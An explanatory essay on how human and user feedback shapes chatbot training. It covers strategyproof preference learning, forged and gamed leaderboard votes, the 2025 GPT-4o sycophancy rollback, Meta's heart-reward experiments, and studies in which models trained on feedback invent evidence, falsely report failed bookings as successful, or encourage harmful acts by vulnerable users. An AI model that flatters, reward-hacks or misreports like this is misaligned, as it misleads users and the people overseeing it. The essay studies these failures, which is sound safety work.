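Suppose three people compare two versions of a chatbot on many recipes. Version A writes long recipes and version B short ones. The developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how strongly each person prefers A, then averages the three results and releases the winner:

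| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.33, so A wins | +1, so A wins |
| Person 3 exaggerates | +1 | +1 | −5 | −1, so B wins | +1, so A wins |

Person 3 can do this without stating a number. The formula infers how strong a preference is from how consistently a person chooses, and someone with a true preference of −1 would choose B in 73% of comparisons. If person 3 instead chooses B in more than 99% of them, even when A's recipe is clearly better, their preference appears to be −5. Pooling the votes wouldn't help, because A's share would still fall from 58% to 49% if everyone judged the same number of recipes.

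The median, or middle value, stays at +1 however far person 3 exaggerates. But it would also stay at +1 if person 3's honest preference were −5, perhaps because long recipes are unusable with their screen reader. A method that ignores exaggerated preferences will also ignore some honest ones from people who have much more at stake.

### What strategyproof learning guarantees

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. It calls a training method strategyproof if no one can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. Two existing methods designed for people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one, a single dishonest person can, in the worst case, make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference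 about something nobody really cares about.

The guarantee can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a theorem about elections, which implies that a rule nobody can exploit must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Nobody can therefore exploit a majority vote between versions A and B, but training can adjust a model in countless ways, and a rule that considers only two of them may miss every good one.

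That result is about the worst case, and the researchers show that stronger assumptions allow a better compromise. Their method estimates how much each person cares about each quality, such as length or warmth, and takes the median for each quality. Because those estimates are uncertain, it then picks the model that does best under the least favourable values the data allow. Leaving out constants and a factor for how varied each person's comparisons are, the results are:

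most that one person can gain by lying ≈ √(*d*/*n*)

loss compared with the best model ≈ √(*d*/*k*) + *k* × √(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes. If everyone makes four times as many comparisons, a liar can gain only half as much. Doubling the number of people reduces the first part of the loss but doubles the second, unless each person also makes four times as many comparisons.

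The method assumes that a person's preference is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model can change each quality independently. In real answers the qualities are linked. For example, a recipe can't become much more detailed without getting longer. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, which paid raters can provide but most users won't. A developer can easily borrow the table's comparison of the average with the median. If the two favour different versions, a few people with extreme reports are deciding the result, and someone should find out whether they have a good reason.

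### Forged votes on public rankings

A public leaderboard is an obvious target for manipulation because a high rank is worth money. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that about a thousand dishonest votes could alter the ranking in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without adequate defences. Removing only two votes changed the leader in the earlier study of Arena's fragility, but those were the most influential votes in a nearly tied contest.

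The site already had protection against automated traffic, limits on how fast people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Their analysis indicates that the measures make an attack substantially more expensive.

Since no defence stops every forged vote, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose publishing how many each claim could withstand. Their method works like a series of bets. To test whether model A is better than model B, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets a fixed share of the money on A in every vote. Say a win for A multiplies the money by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9 and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A has no real advantage and all the votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5%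 chance of ever reaching $20. A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1.1, so the number of forged votes that the claim can withstand is

ln(money / 20) / ln(1.1), rounded down

If A wins 600 votes and loses 400, the gambler ends up with about $3.4 million, and the claim withstands 126 forged votes. No method could guarantee protection against more than 200, because removing 200 forged wins would leave a tie. If A wins 510 and loses 490, the gambler ends up with about five cents and the method certifies nothing. In practice, Khosravi and Huo run 14 gamblers with bets of different sizes and combine the results.

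The guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the published figures and casts all the forged votes at once. If the attacker can change genuine votes after seeing them, a claim can withstand only about half as many (60 instead of 126 in the example), because turning a loss into a win removes a factor of 0.9 as well as adding a factor of 1.1. The method can also allow for companies that test many private versions of a model and publish only the best, and this allowance grows slowly with the number of versions.

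Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million real Arena votes. When one model was clearly better than another, the conclusion that it was better could withstand about 2,000 forged votes, but for some close pairs it couldn't withstand any. For example, when they tested all pairs at once, they couldn't certify that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In simulated attacks on the same data, a few hundred rigged votes could make ordinary confidence intervals support a false ranking.

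Readers can use a certificate to see how much cheating they'd have to suspect before doubting a claim. It is most useful alongside an estimate of how many forged votes could get past the site's defences. It doesn't show whether anyone has cheated or correct for honest voters who favour longer answers.

Those defences also add effort for honest people, who must log in or pass a test even though they already get little in return for voting. The casual visitors who leave may be the ones whose opinions the site most lacks. A site could avoid some of this by accepting everyone's votes but counting only those from established accounts in the public ranking. It could then compare the two sets of votes to see how much the restriction changes the result.

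## Using user feedback to train and release models

Honest feedback can mislead a developer as badly as forged votes once the developer trains a model to attract it. Suppose users leave a heart on 0.1% of a chatbot's ordinary answers, and on 0.2% of answers that contain an excellent recipe or end with a warm goodbye. If every version of the chatbot says goodbye equally often, a rise in hearts means the recipes have improved. But training for hearts reinforces whatever attracts them, and adding a goodbye is much easier than improving a recipe, so hearts could double without the recipes getting any better.

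Training models on user feedback is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. If the score comes from users' approval, a common result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Releasing whichever of many versions gets the most heart reactions also favours sycophancy, though more weakly, even if the developer never trains on those reactions.

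### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

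OpenAI explains in its account of the failure that it trains the model with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one. If the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher, the frank answer still wins overall. It also wins if, instead,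 another change cuts its lead under the main reward to 0.5 points. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1 points.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

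Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test were also more likely to come back to the new version each day, so retention was misleading in the same way as the ratings. The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

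Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included the restored version. A developer who compares each new version only with the last one can miss a fault that builds up over several releases.

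OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional trial phase for interested users and give more weight to hands-on testing.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help if people tire of flattery, but not if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, since the flattering version also did well on that measure.

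### Should developers train on thumbs at all?

Some critics of the update concluded that developers should never use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. A model that learns to exploit a maths test gives wrong answers that pass the test, whereas one that learns to exploit users' approval becomes good at manipulating people, possibly in ways nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI maintains that the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

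These views are compatible, since a signal can be informative until a model learns to exploit it. They lead to different policies mainly where users can't judge the answer. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's programming agent on users' reactions, argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This argument is persuasive for code, which users can run. But users who enjoy flattery won't report it as a problem, and neither will users who thank a chatbot for a booking without knowing that it was never made.

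Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are therefore safest for finding faults and riskiest as a direct training reward for advice, companionship and work the user doesn't see. Excluding them from training wouldn't solve the whole problem, because training on paid raters' judgements can also produce models that mislead those raters.

### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the most detailed public experiment on rewarding a model for users' reactions. They chose heart reactions as the reward partly because hearts were linked to retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

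If 40% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would mean 41.9% return. But that increase goes with a 10-percentage-point difference in the rate of hearts, which is 100 times the average rate of 0.1%. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to return, which a correlation can't establish.

Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, using a million messages, 100,000 of which had received one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style.

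Each heart belongs to a different conversation, so this data contains no direct comparisons. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues discarded one answer from each pair in a public set of pairwise choices. A reward model trained on the remaining answers predicted people's choices only 3% less accurately than one trained on the pairs. The lack of comparisons is therefore not a serious obstacle to training on thumbs or hearts.

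Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts closely tracked the change in hearts in live A/B tests (correlation 0.95). But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to attract hearts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to do so.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts varied:

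| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in predicted hearts (calculated) | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

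With a million prompts per version, the changes in hearts have margins of error of about nine percentage points either way. Both of the reward model's predictions fall within those margins, so it was still reasonably good at predicting hearts, but hearts had become less closely connected to good answers.

The paper's summary states that Meta achieved the 28% rise while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but its figures show losses in both. The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts and by 16% in the version with the highest weight. Those percentages mean little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger loss, a gap of 0.25 in scores, implies that people would prefer the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time, and the smaller loss implies about 52%. These rates are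 predictions based on another reward model's scores, since the paper doesn't report human judgements of the three versions.

The most obvious hack was saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, with messages like "Bye! Sending Love!", and it said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

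But the extra goodbyes account for little of the increase. If they still attract hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts, far less than the 28% increase. Most of it probably came from a more cheerful tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Banning the word "bye" would remove the goodbyes but leave most of the effect in place.

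Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when an answer is already helpful enough, so that charm can't make up for a worse answer. They haven't tested this, and it would depend on the helpfulness score being hard to exploit.

### Why Meta's character chatbots kept only two signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, describes a more cautious use of users' signals in developing 15 versions of the model behind chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project aimed for engagement, so it counted more use as success whether or not people were better off. Even so, the main reward came from trained annotators' pairwise choices, because the researchers found users' signals too noisy.

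The team trained models to predict five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, left a heart, gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down or wrote feedback. They kept only the continuation and thumbs-up signals, which had performed most consistently and, in a small study, agreed well with the annotators' preferences. These signals help rank candidate answers when the team selects examples for the next model to imitate, but they aren't used as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

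Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this:

- People rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but may give one to the answer that follows, so a model would learn to write at length instead of asking.
- They often press it at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the answer.
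- A user who was already pleased makes the latest answer look better than it is.

Version 12 showed the effects of too much optimisation. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live A/B test, chatbot users used the chatbots 2.9% less, and the measure of how regularly people used them hardly changed.

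The Meta team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning. Other developers shouldn't copy that threshold, because it is based on one clear failure and on Meta's own reward models. They can still score each version on two separate sets of conversations and investigate when the results diverge.

Meta also monitors unintended changes in style. The team measures features such as length and the use of lists, emojis and stock phrases. It compares them between preferred and rejected answers, between accepted and discarded training examples, and across the model's outputs after each stage of training. If preferred answers contain far more emojis, for instance, the reward model may be learning to reward emojis. Emoji use jumped around versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data.

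Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop the chatbot from using it more. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text the reward model saw, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the same conversations, so the team also cleans the conversation histories.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and up to 19.4% in how much they used them. This is good evidence that careful use of feedback can raise engagement without obvious damage to style. The project didn't set out to measure whether people benefited, so the gains don't show that they did.

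### Models tuned to win Arena votes

Companies can also optimise for a public leaderboard. In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena and, after criticism from users, acknowledged that it had tuned that version for the site. The Decoder reports that the ordinary Maverick model performed significantly worse on Arena. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank would have used a different model from the one people had voted for.

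Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could try several versions and publish only the best. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but they also tested the effect directly by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

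Two scores can easily differ by 17 points by chance when each has a margin of error of about 20 points. But chance inflates the result more if a company can choose the highest of many scores. If it enters 27 identical models, each with a typical error of 11 points, the best score will be about 22 points too high on average.

Arena replied that private testing helps companies find the version people like best, and that simulations of equally strong variants are unrealistic. The second point is fair as it applies to the size of the problem. If the true scores of the 27 variants typically vary by 20 points, the winner's measured score will be about 46 points above the average variant, with about 35 of those points due to real differences and 11 due to luck. Collecting new votes after the company has chosen a variant removes the part due to luck.

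Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent estimates. They put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

New votes can't correct for a model having learned what Arena's voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which gave them more opportunity to train on it. Arena considers a model better if it suits millions of people's preferences, but this is true only to the extent that voters share the preferences of the people who will use the model and can tell good answers from bad ones.

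### Models that learn to fool people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters can't reliably tell whether a model's output is correct. A small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes each to decide whether the choice was right, and earned more if they judged correctly. In a second task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

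The researchers compared the models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | Rise in wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Questions | Reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

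The models barely became more accurate, but they got better at defending mistakes, for example by inventing evidence or quoting selectively from the passage. Their programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the kinds of tests evaluators tended to write.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead, so this is stronger evidence than experiments that instruct a model to deceive. However, the tasks were close to the limit of what people could judge in the time. Even before the training, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with an hour to read the passage might have resisted the false arguments. But many real raters are in the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, with a few minutes to judge an answer that would take much longer to check.

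In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the user. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

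In another task, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, and none 13% of the time.

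Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Removing bad conversations from the training data with an AI judge worked better, but the model sometimes still manipulated users in subtler ways. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration.

The experiment can't show how common such behaviour would be among real users. Williams and colleagues gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify. The experiment does show that ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a model to treat a small group of users badly, even when nobody intends it.

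The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces sycophancy to reward models that learn to score answers higher when they match the user's opinion. It separates open agreement from a subtler kind, in which a model argues for what the user already believes and leaves out the evidence against it. A test that looks only for compliments would miss this subtler kind.

### A release decision with conflicting evidence

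Suppose a developer wants to replace version A of a chatbot with version B, which it has trained partly on thumbs. Both have passed the usual safety tests, and 200,000 users have tried each one in an A/B test:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Thumbs up | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Thumbs down | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 84% |
| Users who came back the next week | 40.0% | 40.6% |

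Several expert testers object that B agrees with people too readily.

The developer should check the numbers first, because this takes little effort. If the assignment was random, the rises in thumbs up and retention are too large to be due to chance. The fall of 100 in thumbs down could be due to chance. So B attracts more praise, but there is no clear evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

The developer should next turn the testers' objection into something it can measure. It can ask ten people who don't know about the dispute to read unlabelled conversations with A and B and say which version flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, nine or more would pick B only about 1% of the time. The developer can then write 300 prompts whose honest answer is unwelcome. In one, a user proudly plans to serve guests a carbonara that has been out of the fridge since yesterday. Raters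 who know the right answers, but not which version wrote each reply, mark whether the chatbot gave in.

The developer should set the limit before it sees the results, and also test an older version in case A is already too agreeable. If A gives in on 12% of the prompts and B on 31%, that should block the release however good the thumbs ratings and retention figures are, because giving in to people may be what raised them.

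Even if B had done no worse than A, the testers' objection would deserve an answer. They could point to the conversations that bothered them, and the developer could write new prompts based on those. A concern that nobody can yet explain is a good reason to wait while someone investigates. If the testers turn out to simply dislike exclamation marks, users' preferences should decide.

The third check covers people and tasks whose problems an average would hide. The developer should test B on conversations with people who are distressed or unusually dependent on it, and on tasks whose results users can't see, such as bookings. The A/B test is a poor substitute because some of these problems are rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would take about 148,000 users per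 version and an accurate way to recognise those conversations. A clear increase in dangerous advice or in false claims of success should also block the release.

The source of B's extra approval is worth examining only after that. If nearly all of it comes from companionship and hardly any from cooking or coding, B is probably more charming but not more useful. The developer can also ask a random sample of users a day later whether the answer helped. These results needn't block the release on their own, but they show how much the developer would lose by delaying it.

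To repair B, the developer can retrain it several times, leaving out one change each time, and see which version stops giving in. The developer also has to test the final combination, because changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. If lowering the weight on thumbs ratings brings the figure back to 12%, the new version should go through the same checks with 300 new prompts, because repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the old ones means optimising for that test too.
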